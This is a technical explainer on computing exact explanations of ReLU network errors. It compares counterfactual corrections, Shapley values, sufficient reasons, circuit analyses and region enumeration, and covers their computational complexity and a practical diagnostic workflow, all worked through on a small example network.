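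CONFEX accepts a correction only if the right class is the only one in the set. In a two-class network with a positive q, a correction to "positive" therefore needs a score above q instead of above 0. If q were 1 in the example network, C would have to move just past (1.5, 2), which is 1.41 away. This pushes the correction further past the boundary, but it may still be where there are no data. The 90% guarantee also applies only to inputs that resemble the calibration data, and a search for the nearest correction doesn't produce typical inputs.

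The full method, CONFEX-Tree, therefore divides the input space into small boxes and computes a separate threshold from the calibration examples in each. It rejects any candidate that is too far from the examples in its box. All of this fits into the mixed-integer problem, so the solver still finds the nearest input that meets the constraints. Bilkhoo and colleagues measured plausibility with the Local Outlier Factor, scoring a correction +1 if it was consistent with data from the target class and −1 if it was an outlier:

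| Method | Housing: distance | Housing: plausibility | Credit: distance | Credit: plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest correction | 0.02 | 0.38 | 1.69 | 0.50 |
| One threshold | 0.03 | 0.36 | 1.83 | 0.23 |
| CONFEX-Tree | 0.21 | 0.72 | 2.58 | 1.00 |

On the housing data, the share of plausible corrections rose from about 69% to 86%, while the average distance grew tenfold. A single threshold didn't help on either dataset. These figures somewhat overstate CONFEX-Tree's performance, because they come from the box size that gave the most plausible results. With the same box size and a 99% target on the housing data, every correction was an outlier.

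The guarantee depends on the box size too. Bilkhoo and colleagues tested the guarantee on real inputs with known labels, choosing the nearest ones that met the constraints. For the housing network, the single threshold fell 19 percentage points short of its 90% target. CONFEX-Tree exceeded the target with the smallest boxes but fell 21 points short with boxes four times as wide. Someone using CONFEX to explain an error therefore needs suitable calibration data and a well-chosen box size, and can't get either from the network's weights.

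### How people correct the same errors

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) asked 42 computer science students to edit 50 of the 107 handwritten digits that a convolutional network had misclassified in a test set. The students saw each digit with its wrong and right labels, and used a digital pen and eraser to help the program label it correctly. Half were told to make the smallest changes possible. Five more students did the same for 30 misclassified doodles of objects such as bicycles and pizzas. Delaney and colleagues averaged the edits for each image and compared the result with the output of four counterfactual methods.

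People made much larger changes than three of the four methods. Students told to make the smallest possible changes edited less than the other students, but still more than those three methods. The fourth method, Revise, uses a generative model to draw a new image, and it changed the digits about as much as people did, or more.

The network also classified the human corrections with more confidence. Delaney and colleagues ran it repeatedly on each corrected digit with random units switched off, and the average probability of the right class was 0.94 for the human versions and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the four methods. For the doodles, it was 0.71 for the human versions and between 0.16 and 0.34 for the methods. People tended to add a missing part, such as rotor blades on a helicopter that the network had classified as a mushroom. The methods that produced a correction for that doodle changed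 a few pixels almost imperceptibly.

Delaney and colleagues conclude that people aim for a typical example of the right class. Most of their measures support this, but on one measure of how well an image fits the data, Revise scored higher than people on both datasets. Averaging many people's drawings may also have made the human corrections look more typical than any single drawing. Averaging can't explain the larger changes, because the size of an averaged edit is never greater than the average size of the individual edits.

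None of the four methods was exact. An exact solver would find corrections at least as close by the same measure of distance, so its corrections would probably differ from people's even more. But the way people correct an image isn't necessarily what helps them understand an error. Delaney and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, in which 1,150 people made doodles for a network to recognise. When the network got one wrong, seeing other examples of the intended object improved people's understanding of the system, but seeing similar doodles from other classes did not.

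## Why can two exact explanations of the same error disagree?

In the region formula at A, x1 contributes +1 to the score. Its exact Shapley value, with (0, 0) as the reference input, is −0.5. The minimal sufficient reason for the same answer is x2 = 3, which leaves out x1. So x1 helped cause this false positive according to the first explanation, worked against it according to the second, and made no difference according to the third.

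### Three accounts of one false positive

The Shapley value, which SHAP estimates, averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could be added. Here, adding a feature means switching it from its value in the reference input to its actual value. For a network with n features,

φᵢ = Σ [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't contain i. The value function v(S) is the score when the features in S have their actual values and the others have their reference values. For A, this requires four scores:

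| Features at their actual values | Input | h1 | h2 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| x1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | −2.5 |
| x2 | (0, 3) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| both | (1, 3) | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |

Switching x1 first lowers the score by 2, and switching it after x2 raises the score by 1, so its average change is −0.5. Switching x2 first raises the score by 1, and switching it after x1 raises the score by 4, so its average change is 2.5. The two averages add up to 2, the difference between A's score and the reference score.

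The drop of 2 happens at (1, 0), where h2 is on. At A, h2 is off, so this drop did not affect A's score. The region formula describes only the calculation at A, which is why it gives x1 a contribution of +1. The Shapley value describes how much x1 changes the score, on average, on the way from (0, 0) to A. The sufficient reason describes whether x1 can change the answer. With x2 at 3, x1 can move the score anywhere between 0.5 and 3.5, but the score always stays above 0, so the answer does not change. All three statements are true, and they conflict only if each is shortened to "the importance of x1".

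The explanations disagree more sharply at C. With the same reference input, the Shapley values are −0.5 for x1 and +0.5 for x2, so x2 seems to have moved the network towards the right answer. Yet x2 = 1 alone forces the miss, and both features contribute 0 in the region formula.

### Choices that exactness leaves open

The weights don't determine which reference input to use. These are the exact Shapley values for three choices:

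| Reference | A: x1 | A: x2 | C: x1 | C: x2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | −0.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Average over all inputs | −0.31 | 1.56 | 0.55 | −1.30 |

In the last row, v(S) is the average score when the features outside S vary evenly between 0 and 4. The network gives (0, 0) and (0, 2) the same score, −0.5, but replacing one with the other reverses the sign of the attribution for x1 at A and for both features at C. Software usually averages over a sample of the training data, so its results depend on which examples are sampled.

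Contributions in the region formula depend on where a feature's zero lies, but not on its units, because the weight shrinks as the value grows. The nearest correction is sensitive to units, and also to the measure of distance. At B, four reasonable choices give four different corrections:

| Distance to minimise | Change in x1 | Change in x2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of the changes | 0 | +0.67 |
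| Euclidean distance | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| Largest single change | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Euclidean, with x1 recorded in units ten times larger | −1.83 | +0.06 |

All changes are in the original units. The correction is entirely to x2 in the first row and almost entirely to x1 in the last.

Sufficient reasons need no reference input, but they do depend on the domain, and even with the domain settled, an answer may have more than one minimal reason. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, use a function of three features that can each be 0 or 1. It returns 1 if x1 and x2 are both 1, or if x1 is 0 and x3 is 1. A ReLU network with two hidden units can compute it:

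score = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) + max(0, x3 − x1) − 0.5.

At (1, 1, 1) the answer is positive, and both {x1, x2} and {x2, x3} are minimal reasons. Holding x1 and x2 keeps the first unit on. Holding x2 and x3 also works because, if x1 changes to 0, the second unit switches on as the first switches off. The deletion algorithm would return just one of these pairs, and someone who saw only that pair might conclude that the input left out had nothing to do with the answer. The region formula agrees with {x1, x2}, since x1 and x2 each contribute 1 and x3 contributes 0.

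### Can an exact Shapley value mislead?

Huang and Marques-Silva use this function as part of a broader attack on Shapley values. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. They take v(S) to be the function's average output over all inputs that share the features in S. This gives the following Shapley values at two inputs:

| Input | Output | x1 | x2 | x3 | Minimal reasons |
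| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.125 | {x1, x2} and {x2, x3} |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.375 | 0.125 | {x1, x2} |

At the first input, x1 is relevant but gets a score of 0. At the second, x3 is irrelevant but gets 0.125, the same score it got when it was relevant.

The ranking can be completely wrong by this standard. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a decision tree with three features in which the first feature alone fixes the output at 1. The exact Shapley values are 0 for that feature, 0.08 for the second and −0.5 for the third, so ranking the features by absolute value puts the only relevant one last. This tree uses the arbitrary numbers 0, 1, 4 and 7 as classes, but *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can also outrank relevant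 ones in functions with only two outputs, for any number of variables. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example with four features, a tree in which the one irrelevant feature ranks first.

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives a smaller example of how this happens. Its function has two features and returns 1 whenever x1 is 1. If x1 is 0, it returns −0.5 when x2 is 0 and 1.5 when x2 is 1. At the input (1, 1), fixing x1 first raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, and fixing it after x2 lowers the average from 1.25 to 1. The two changes cancel, so x1 gets a score of 0, while x2 gets 0.25. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) replaces −0.5 and 1.5 with 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α. Then x1 still gets 0 and x2 gets α. Changing the function only where x1 is 0 can therefore give x2 any score, even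 though x2 has no effect on the output while x1 stays at 1.

Létoffé and colleagues call a Shapley value misleading when it disagrees with relevance, but a defender of Shapley values can reject that definition. At A, x1 is irrelevant to the answer but can move the score by up to 3 points, so a measure of effects on the score should not ignore it. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) adds that Shapley values also don't correlate with the information from adversarial examples. This is not much of an independent test, because a feature belongs to some minimal reason exactly when it belongs to some contrastive set.

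The defence works less well for the function with two features. There, x1 gets 0 because two effects cancel, so it would be wrong to read the 0 as "no contribution", the meaning given in the earlier literature on these scores. A valid average over many inputs can still be a poor guide to one of them.

### A different value function

In 2023 the critics argued against using Shapley values for explanation, but by 2024 they blamed only the value function used to compute them. Using a single reference input instead of an average doesn't solve the problem. In one of Létoffé and colleagues' examples, a function returns 1 if x1 is 1 and 2·x2 otherwise. At (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference, x1 gets a Shapley value of 0 and x2 gets 1, even though x1 = 1 alone fixes the output.

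They also say that scores with a single reference are well defined only when each feature has two possible values, but their proof shows only that two networks can have the same scores and different sufficient reasons. This can happen because the scores use only inputs that mix actual and reference values, and the networks can differ on other inputs.

Their replacement sets v(S) to 1 if S is a sufficient reason and to 0 otherwise. A feature's score then depends on how often adding it makes an insufficient set sufficient. Shapley and Shubik's 1954 index of voting power is calculated the same way, from how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature gets 0 if and only if it is irrelevant. At A and C, x1 gets 0 and x2 gets 1. At B, where the minimal reason contains both features, each gets 0.5. At (1, 1, 1) in the function with two minimal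 reasons, x2 gets 2/3 and the others get 1/6 each.

Because these scores are built from the sufficient reasons, they agree with those reasons and also depend on the domain. If A's features may change by at most 0.8, x1 and x2 get 0.5 each instead of 0 and 1. The scores are never negative, so they can't show that a feature worked against the error.

Scores that are 0 for exactly the irrelevant features can also be harder to compute. According to *Shapley Revisited* (2025), deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple kinds of classifier. Such a score would show whether a feature is relevant, so a fast general method for computing it is unlikely. To save time, Marques-Silva and colleagues estimate the scores by sampling and check sufficiency only against a set of example inputs. That check is exact for the examples but guarantees nothing about the network's other inputs.

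An option that needs less computation sets v(S) to the share of inputs matching S that get the same answer as the original. Létoffé and colleagues tried this on 112 inputs across six decision trees, which came from an earlier paper of theirs written to expose the flaw. The standard SHAP tool ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one on 43 inputs, and the modified version never did. However, the modification can't help every classifier. When a function has only the outputs 0 and 1 and the answer is 1, the new value function is identical to the old one, so x1 would still get 0 at (1, 1, 1).

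### Computing the values exactly

Computing exact Shapley values for neural networks is #P-hard in general, which researchers consider even harder than NP-hard. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) finds that, for binarized networks, the computation becomes efficient if both width and sparsity are fixed, but stays hard if only depth is fixed.

*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) uses methods from neural network verification instead of going through every set of features. Its algorithm, VeriSHAP, groups the sets by which features they must include and which they must leave out. For each group, it calculates lower and upper bounds on how much the feature of interest can change the output. It multiplies these by the group's total weight and adds up the results across groups. It then splits groups into smaller ones to tighten the bounds. For x1 at A, with (0, 0) as the reference,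 the first bounds can be no tighter than −2 and 1. Splitting on whether x2 has its actual value gives exactly −0.5.

The algorithm can stop splitting once the change is linear within every group, so a linear model needs no splits and a ReLU network may need few. Boetius and colleagues report that VeriSHAP handles search spaces orders of magnitude larger than earlier exact methods. Its output is still exact only for the chosen background data, and different background data would give different exact values.

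An explanation can also be exact for a substitute rather than for the network itself. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) introduces TN-SHAP, which computes Shapley values quickly and exactly for a multilinear surrogate, a simpler function fitted to the original model. How well these values describe the original model depends on how closely the surrogate fits it.

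### Do axioms settle the matter?

Another way to choose between methods is to list properties that any good method should have. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) examines three popular properties. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the score and a reference score. Sensitivity requires a feature that never affects the output to have an attribution of 0. Linearity requires the attributions for a sum of two models to equal the sum of the two models' attributions.

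For smooth models, they prove that any method with these properties gives the gradient times the difference from the reference, plus a remainder. If the method also responds in a controlled way to changes in the model, they can bound the remainder by how sharply the model curves. They suggest extending the result to ReLU networks by smoothing the corners. But the closer a smoothed network comes to the original, the more sharply it curves at each corner, so the bound on the remainder grows without limit. The remainder can matter. In the example network, Shapley values with (0, 0) as the reference have all three properties, but they assign −0.5 to x1 at A, while the gradient method assigns +1.

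Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider completeness and sensitivity too restrictive and keep only linearity. They start with models that output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, and decide how to attribute those outputs. They then approximate any continuous model by adding up many of these models, and add up the attributions in the same way. Different rules for attributing the box models' outputs lead to different existing methods.

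One of their rules scores each feature by the model's average output when that feature is held at its actual value. At A, with the features rescaled to 0–1, this rule gives x1 a score of 0.375 and x2 a score of 2.25, whereas the Shapley calculation over the same evenly spread inputs gave x1 a score of −0.31. The framework makes the choice between methods explicit, but someone still has to choose the rule for the boxes.

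### Many circuits for the same behaviour

The disagreements so far have come from different questions or different settings. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for disagreement when the question and the standards stay the same. They studied mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find the algorithm a network has learned, and used networks small enough that they could enumerate the candidate explanations.

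Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and then searched in two ways for explanations made of logic gates.

In their first search, Méloux and colleagues started with circuits, meaning parts of the network that connect its inputs to its output. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed and kept those that gave the right answer on all the validation data. They then looked for ways to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate whose output matched the unit's activations. They found 85 such circuits, with an average of about 536 valid readings each, or 45,543 in total.

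In the second search, the researchers started with an algorithm, such as a particular combination of AND and OR gates, and looked for units that could represent its intermediate results. They tested these units by replacing their activations with those from another input. A match was perfect if the network's output always changed as the algorithm's did when the researchers replaced the corresponding intermediate results. They tried only two algorithms for this network and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

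As the hidden layers widened from two to five units, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2% did in the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

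These counts depend partly on the researchers' counting rules. They counted a circuit with one superfluous connection as a separate circuit, so the 85 perfect circuits aren't 85 very different explanations of the network. But they also left out readings in which several units together represent one gate, and they skipped the densest circuits when testing larger networks. Regardless of these choices, two different algorithms match the same network perfectly.

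Away from a boundary, the weights and the input determine a single region formula and a single list of active paths. Ambiguity arises when someone replaces that calculation with a simpler description in terms of logic gates. Like the pruned pathways that Khakzar and colleagues examined, a circuit may also reach the right answer by a route the full network didn't use.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, followed this up in three small language models. The models answered two-step questions, such as naming the villain who opposes the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets by replacing their activations with those from the question about the first step. In 28 cases, replacing all 12 activations made the model prefer the intermediate answer ("Simba") to the final one ("Scar"). In 17 of those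 cases, either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough to cause the same change. Yavuz identified these pairs from the models' output values and didn't check them by generating text.

### Can several explanations all be right?

In philosophy of science, explanatory pluralism is the view that several explanations of one thing can coexist if they serve different purposes or simplify it in different ways. This view fits the disagreement about A well, because the contribution, the Shapley value and the sufficient reason are true answers to different questions. Stating each question removes the apparent conflict. Two minimal reasons for the same answer don't conflict either, as long as nobody presents one as the only reason.

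It is harder to apply to the XOR network, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the purpose and the type of simplification the same. Two different algorithms can't both be the one the network uses. One response they discuss is to stop looking for the real one and accept any explanation that helps people predict or control the network's behaviour. Another is to require more of an explanation, such as accounting for the parts of the network it leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest circuit would be enough, since doing so didn't leave a single explanation in their experiments.

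Accepting more than one exact explanation also makes it easy to pick a convenient one afterwards. Someone who wanted to attribute the false positive at A to x1 could report x1's contribution of +1, and someone who wanted to argue the opposite could report its Shapley value of −0.5. Both numbers would be exact. Choosing the question, the reference input and the domain before computing anything would make this much harder.

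## How large can a network be before exact explanations cost too much?

The size limit depends on the kind of explanation. Finding the region formula for one input takes little computation in a network of any size. Testing whether a set of features is sufficient, finding the nearest correction and listing all the regions can each take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Even when the computation is easy, the result may be too long to use.

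### The cost of one formula

The gradient that supplies the formula's weights takes only a few times as long to compute as a forward pass, so a computer that can run the network can nearly always produce the formula. Describing the region takes more computation because every hidden unit adds an inequality that needs its own gradient. The added computation is negligible for a network with 28 hidden units but very large for one with 28 million.

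A "why" explanation by the method of Woods and colleagues also requires solving one linear program per inequality. Each linear program gets larger as the network grows, so the total time rises faster than linearly, although they describe it as linear. The computation is still manageable for any small network.

Their "why not" search, by contrast, may have to try many activation patterns. With 28 hidden units, there are 28 patterns one flip away from the original, 378 two flips away and 3,276 three flips away. If the right answer first appears three flips away, the search needs at most 3,682 linear programs after the first. In the worst case, it tries all 268 million patterns.

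### How hard are the other questions?

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues classified four questions about a single answer for three kinds of model, all with features that are either 0 or 1.

| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | ReLU network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is this set of features sufficient? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
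| Can changing at most k features alter the answer? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | polynomial time | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some features held, how many inputs get a positive answer? | #P-complete | polynomial time | #P-complete |

NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" has evidence that is quick to check. For the second question, the evidence is the corrected input, which can be checked by counting the changed features and running the network. In coNP, a "no" has such evidence. For example, one counterexample shows that a set of features isn't sufficient. Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if NP problems could be answered in a single step, and #P contains counting problems. A complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in its class.

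These classifications are theorems, but no one has proved that P differs from NP. If the two were equal, the first three questions would all have polynomial-time algorithms.

The proofs encode a known hard problem in the network's weights. When x and y are 0 or 1, max(0, 1 − x) computes NOT x and max(0, x + y − 1) computes x AND y, which is enough to build any logical formula. Suppose a town wants to post guards at as few junctions as possible, with a guard on at least one end of every road. This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete. A network can represent it with one feature per junction, set to 1 if the junction has a guard, and output "positive" exactly when every road is guarded. If all features are 0, the output is negative, and the smallest correction gives the smallest set of junctions that guards every road. So a fast way to find the smallest correction in every ReLU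 network would also solve vertex cover quickly.

Checking sufficiency can require deciding whether a logical formula is true under every assignment, because that holds exactly when the empty set is a sufficient reason for a positive answer.

The deletion algorithm finds a minimal reason by checking sufficiency once per feature, and each check is in coNP. Finding the smallest reason belongs to a class that researchers believe to be harder (third row of the table), so most software computes a minimal reason instead.

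These problems are hard even in networks with only a few layers, but depth can make them harder. Barceló and colleagues show, under a further unproved assumption, that finding small corrections is strictly easier in networks with 6 layers than in networks with 36, provided the weights don't have too many digits. The ReLUs are essential to the hardness. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) points out that without them the usual verification questions are just linear programs.

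Continuous features need a slightly different argument because it is impossible to try all their values. A counterexample is still quick to check if its activation pattern is given, because a linear program can then complete the check. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) studies models that add up one small network per feature. It handles real-valued inputs by restating the question as a reachability problem, which is to determine whether an input that meets one set of conditions can produce an output that meets another.

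### Global and probabilistic reasons

A global sufficient reason is a set of features whose values determine the model's prediction for every input. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that checking whether a set qualifies is coNP-hard even for a linear model. The same check for a single input is easy in a linear model, because one only has to add up the worst-case effect of each feature outside the set.

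The proof uses the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a target T. The numbers become the weights of a linear model with a bias of −T − 1/4, and the model gets one additional feature with a weight of 1/2. If some of the numbers add up to T, switching on only their features gives a score of −1/4. The additional feature can then raise the score to 1/4 and change the model's answer. If no selection adds up to T, every sum misses it by at least 1, so the additional feature never changes the answer. Checking whether the original features always determine the answer therefore requires solving the subset sum problem.

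Asking for a weaker guarantee doesn't help in theory. A probabilistic sufficient reason keeps the network's answer the same for a large share of the other features' possible values, such as 95%, instead of all of them. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), finding such reasons is NP^PP-hard for neural networks, meaning it combines a search with a counting problem. Sampling can estimate the share quickly, but the result is not exact.

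### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some lower bounds on running time rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. ETH states that 3-SAT, a standard problem about whether a logical formula with n variables can be true, takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above 0. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted ETH in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any such exponential and which also counts the solutions.

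*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) used ETH to derive lower bounds on the time needed to detect more than one region in a network with at least two hidden layers. Those bounds are no longer supported, because ETH has been refuted. The paper's NP-hardness and #P-hardness results don't depend on ETH, and neither do the classifications in the table. The refutation doesn't show that P equals NP, because a subexponential running time such as 2^√n still grows faster than any polynomial.

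OpenAI's algorithm won't make verifiers faster. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large.

### When the worst case matters

As a last resort, an exact method can always try every activation pattern and solve a linear program for each. At a thousand linear programs per second, this takes about a second for 10 hidden units, 17 minutes for 20, 12 days for 30 and 35 years for 40.

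Verifiers usually do much better, because many units can't switch anywhere in the domain. If each feature may move by at most ε, the z of a first-layer unit can change by at most ε times the sum of its weights' absolute values. That sum is 2 for both hidden units. At A, z is 2 for h1 and −2 for h2, so neither unit can switch while ε is below 1, and every question about that box can be answered from the region formula without any search. At C, z is −0.5 for both units, so they can switch once ε exceeds 0.25.

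The number of hidden units is therefore a poor predictor of how much computation a particular query needs. A better predictor is the number of units that can be either active or inactive within the domain, which depends on the input and the radius as well as the network. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only the worst case and suggest looking for parameters that better predict difficulty in practice.

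### Listing every region

With n hidden units there are 2ⁿ conceivable activation patterns, but geometry rules out most of them when there are few features. The example network has all four of its possible regions. A third unit in the same layer would raise the number of patterns to eight, but three straight lines cut a plane into at most seven pieces. In general, a single layer of m units with d features produces at most

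C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

regions, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i units from m. For 64 units and five features, this is 8.3 million, compared with 18 quintillion patterns. Woods and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Hanin and Rolnick, among others, for the observation that real networks have far fewer regions than 2ⁿ.

Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *AffineLens*, list all the regions within a bounded domain, one layer at a time:

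1. Take a region, which at first is the whole domain. Use linear programs to find which of the next layer's units have a boundary that crosses it.
2. Start with the piece that contains a known point, and find the centre of the largest ball that fits inside. This centre serves as the piece's representative input.
3. Cross each side of the piece to reach its neighbours, and continue until no new pieces turn up.
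4. Repeat the process inside every piece for the next layer.

Within each region, the next layer's boundaries are flat, so they cut the region into convex pieces. A straight line between any two pieces, shifted slightly if necessary, crosses these boundaries one at a time, so the search finds every piece, whichever one it starts from.

These are the counts for trained networks with one hidden layer, with every feature between −1 and 1:

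| Hidden units | 2 features | 3 features | 4 features | 5 features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 43 | 318 | 852 | 2,684 |
| 32 | 218 | 1,864 | 10,663 | 62,027 |
| 64 | 742 | 15,800 | 188,312 | 2,149,855 |

Increasing the number of features from two to five multiplied the number of regions for 64 units by almost 2,900. The arrangement of the units mattered much less. With three features, 64 units produced 15,800 regions in one layer, 12,442 in two layers of 32 and 10,524 in four layers of 16. The largest number of regions in these tests, 2,294,901, came from four layers of 32 units with only four features.

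Wei and colleagues report no running times, but they say the method takes a lot of computation. They count one linear program per region to find its centre and up to one per crossing unit to find its neighbours. The network with 64 units and five features could therefore require about 140 million linear programs. Listing regions this way seems hopeless for a classifier of 784-pixel images unless it has very few hidden units.

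Woods and colleagues consider a 2024 method by Balestriero and LeCun the best for listing every region. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of regions, although it too has to solve many linear programs. No method's running time can grow much more slowly, because every method has to write out the whole list.

Counting the regions without listing them is also hard. Stargalla and colleagues prove that it is #P-hard for networks with one hidden layer. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-hard.

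They also found six definitions of a region in the literature. These definitions give different counts for a network that computes max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which always equals x. The network has three activation patterns, because both units are off at x = 0. Only two cover more than a single point, and the network has one linear formula. AffineLens separates regions by activation pattern and doesn't merge those with the same formula, so its counts may exceed the number of different linear pieces.

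### Exact but hard to read

Exact explanations often become hard to read before they become hard to compute. In a network with 57 spam features and hidden layers of 16, 8 and 4 units, like the largest ones that Barua and colleagues used, the region formula has 57 weights and a constant. Describing where it holds takes up to 28 inequalities of the same length. Explaining one answer can therefore take 1,682 numbers, while the network has 1,110 parameters. For the digit classifier with ten layers of ten units, the explanation can run to about 79,000 numbers, compared with about 9,000 parameters in the network. Stating the later layers' conditions in terms of earlier units would shorten the explanation, but the reader would then have to read the network itself.

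Removing redundant inequalities helps most when there are few features. Woods and colleagues also suggest describing a region by its corners, which they say gives the lowest and highest value of each feature. The part of A's region where the answer is positive has corners at (0, 2.5), (1.25, 1.25), (4, 4) and (0, 4). The corners describe this part exactly, but the ranges, 0 to 4 for x1 and 1.25 to 4 for x2, also include B, where the answer is negative.

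The number of corners can also grow exponentially with the number of features. A box with 20 features has more than a million. Additional hidden units can add more sides to a region, and therefore more corners. Woods and colleagues are mistaken in saying that the number of corners doesn't depend on the size of the network and is at most 2ᴰ for D features. With two features, that limit would be four, but a six-sided region has six corners.

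### What the remedies give up

One remedy is to make most of the weights 0, so that each formula and inequality contains only a few features. Chu and colleagues did this successfully for clothing images, but they had to train a new network, which may make different errors. Pruning, which removes weights from an existing network, can also change the answer being explained, but this is easy to check for a single input.

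Using fewer features shortens explanations and, as the AffineLens counts show, greatly reduces the number of regions, but it loses whatever information the discarded features carried. Woods and colleagues propose principal component analysis, which replaces the features with a smaller number of weighted mixtures. A formula in terms of the mixtures is short, but putting it in terms of the original features means expanding each mixture, which returns the formula to its full length.

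A third option is to merge regions. *REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) first trains a student network with one wide hidden layer to imitate the original. It then groups the student's activation patterns into 10 to 150 clusters, called regimes, and fits a linear model in each. The final prediction is a weighted average of these models, usually dominated by one. The method uses a separate linear classifier to explain why an input belongs to its regime.

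This makes the predictions less accurate, as results on three tabular datasets show. The first two results are given as root-mean-square error, where lower is better, and the forest cover result as AUC, where higher is better.

| Data | Original network | Student | REALM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bike rentals | 89.5 | 90.4 | 142.3 |
| House prices | 0.515 | 0.525 | 0.608 |
| Forest cover | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.963 |

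The student did almost as well as the original network, so most of the loss came from replacing the student's many regions with a few linear models. On handwritten digits, REALM nearly matched the original.

There are fewer formulas to read, but they aren't much shorter. In the largest regime, the linear model used all 8 housing features, all 54 forest features and, for digits, an average of 2,290 of 2,304 learned image features, nearly three times the number of pixels in the image. The classifier used to explain the regimes was also unreliable on the housing data, with an AUC of 0.74 for its 150 regimes.

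For someone investigating an error, the loss of exactness matters more than the loss of accuracy. Merging the regions of A and B in the example network and averaging their formulas gives 2·x2 − 2.5. At B this is 0.5, so the merged model correctly classifies B as positive and can't explain why the network got B wrong. Cheng and colleagues report how well REALM predicts overall, not how often it repeats the original network's mistakes. Anyone using REALM to explain a mistake would first need to check that it makes the same mistake as the network, and even then the reason may be different.

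## How are false positives and false negatives diagnosed in practice?

Someone investigating a misclassified input doesn't have to settle for one kind of explanation. It makes sense to begin with the calculations that take little computing and use the slower ones to check what they suggest:

1. Run the network on the input and record the score, activation pattern, region formula, contributions and distance to the nearest boundary.
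2. Split the score by path. List the units that stayed off and how far each was from switching on.
3. Compare the error with correctly classified inputs in the same region.
4. Count the training inputs of each class in that region.
5. Compute a minimal sufficient reason for the wrong answer and state its domain.
6. Compute the nearest correction and state the measure of distance.

The first four steps need only forward passes and matrix multiplication, while the last two usually need a solver. Checking the label first is worthwhile, since a wrong label would make these steps pointless.

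### Comparing an error with correct answers

Two inputs in the same region share a formula, so the difference between their scores comes entirely from differences in their features. Suppose people have labelled (0.5, 1.75) negative and (3, 2.5) positive. The example network classifies both correctly, with scores of −0.25 and 2. The first input is in A's region and the second is in B's.

| Error | Compared with | Difference in score | Due to x1 | Due to x2 | Through h1 | Through h2 |
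| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (0.5, 1.75), a correct negative | +1.75 | +0.5 | +1.25 | +1.75 | 0 |
| B | (3, 2.5), a correct positive | −4 | −1 | −3 | 0 | −4 |

A scores higher than the correct negative mostly because its x2 is larger, and the sufficient reason for A is also a value of x2, x2 = 3. At B, h1 has the same value as at the correct positive, so the whole difference in score comes from stronger suppression by h2. The nearest correction supports this diagnosis, since it raises B's score by 2, with 1.6 coming from weakening h2 and only 0.4 from strengthening h1.

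These differences depend on which correctly classified input one picks, but not on where a feature's zero lies, because any shift cancels out. A sensible choice is the average of all correctly classified inputs of the right class in the region. The region is convex, so the average lies inside it and the formula is exact there too.
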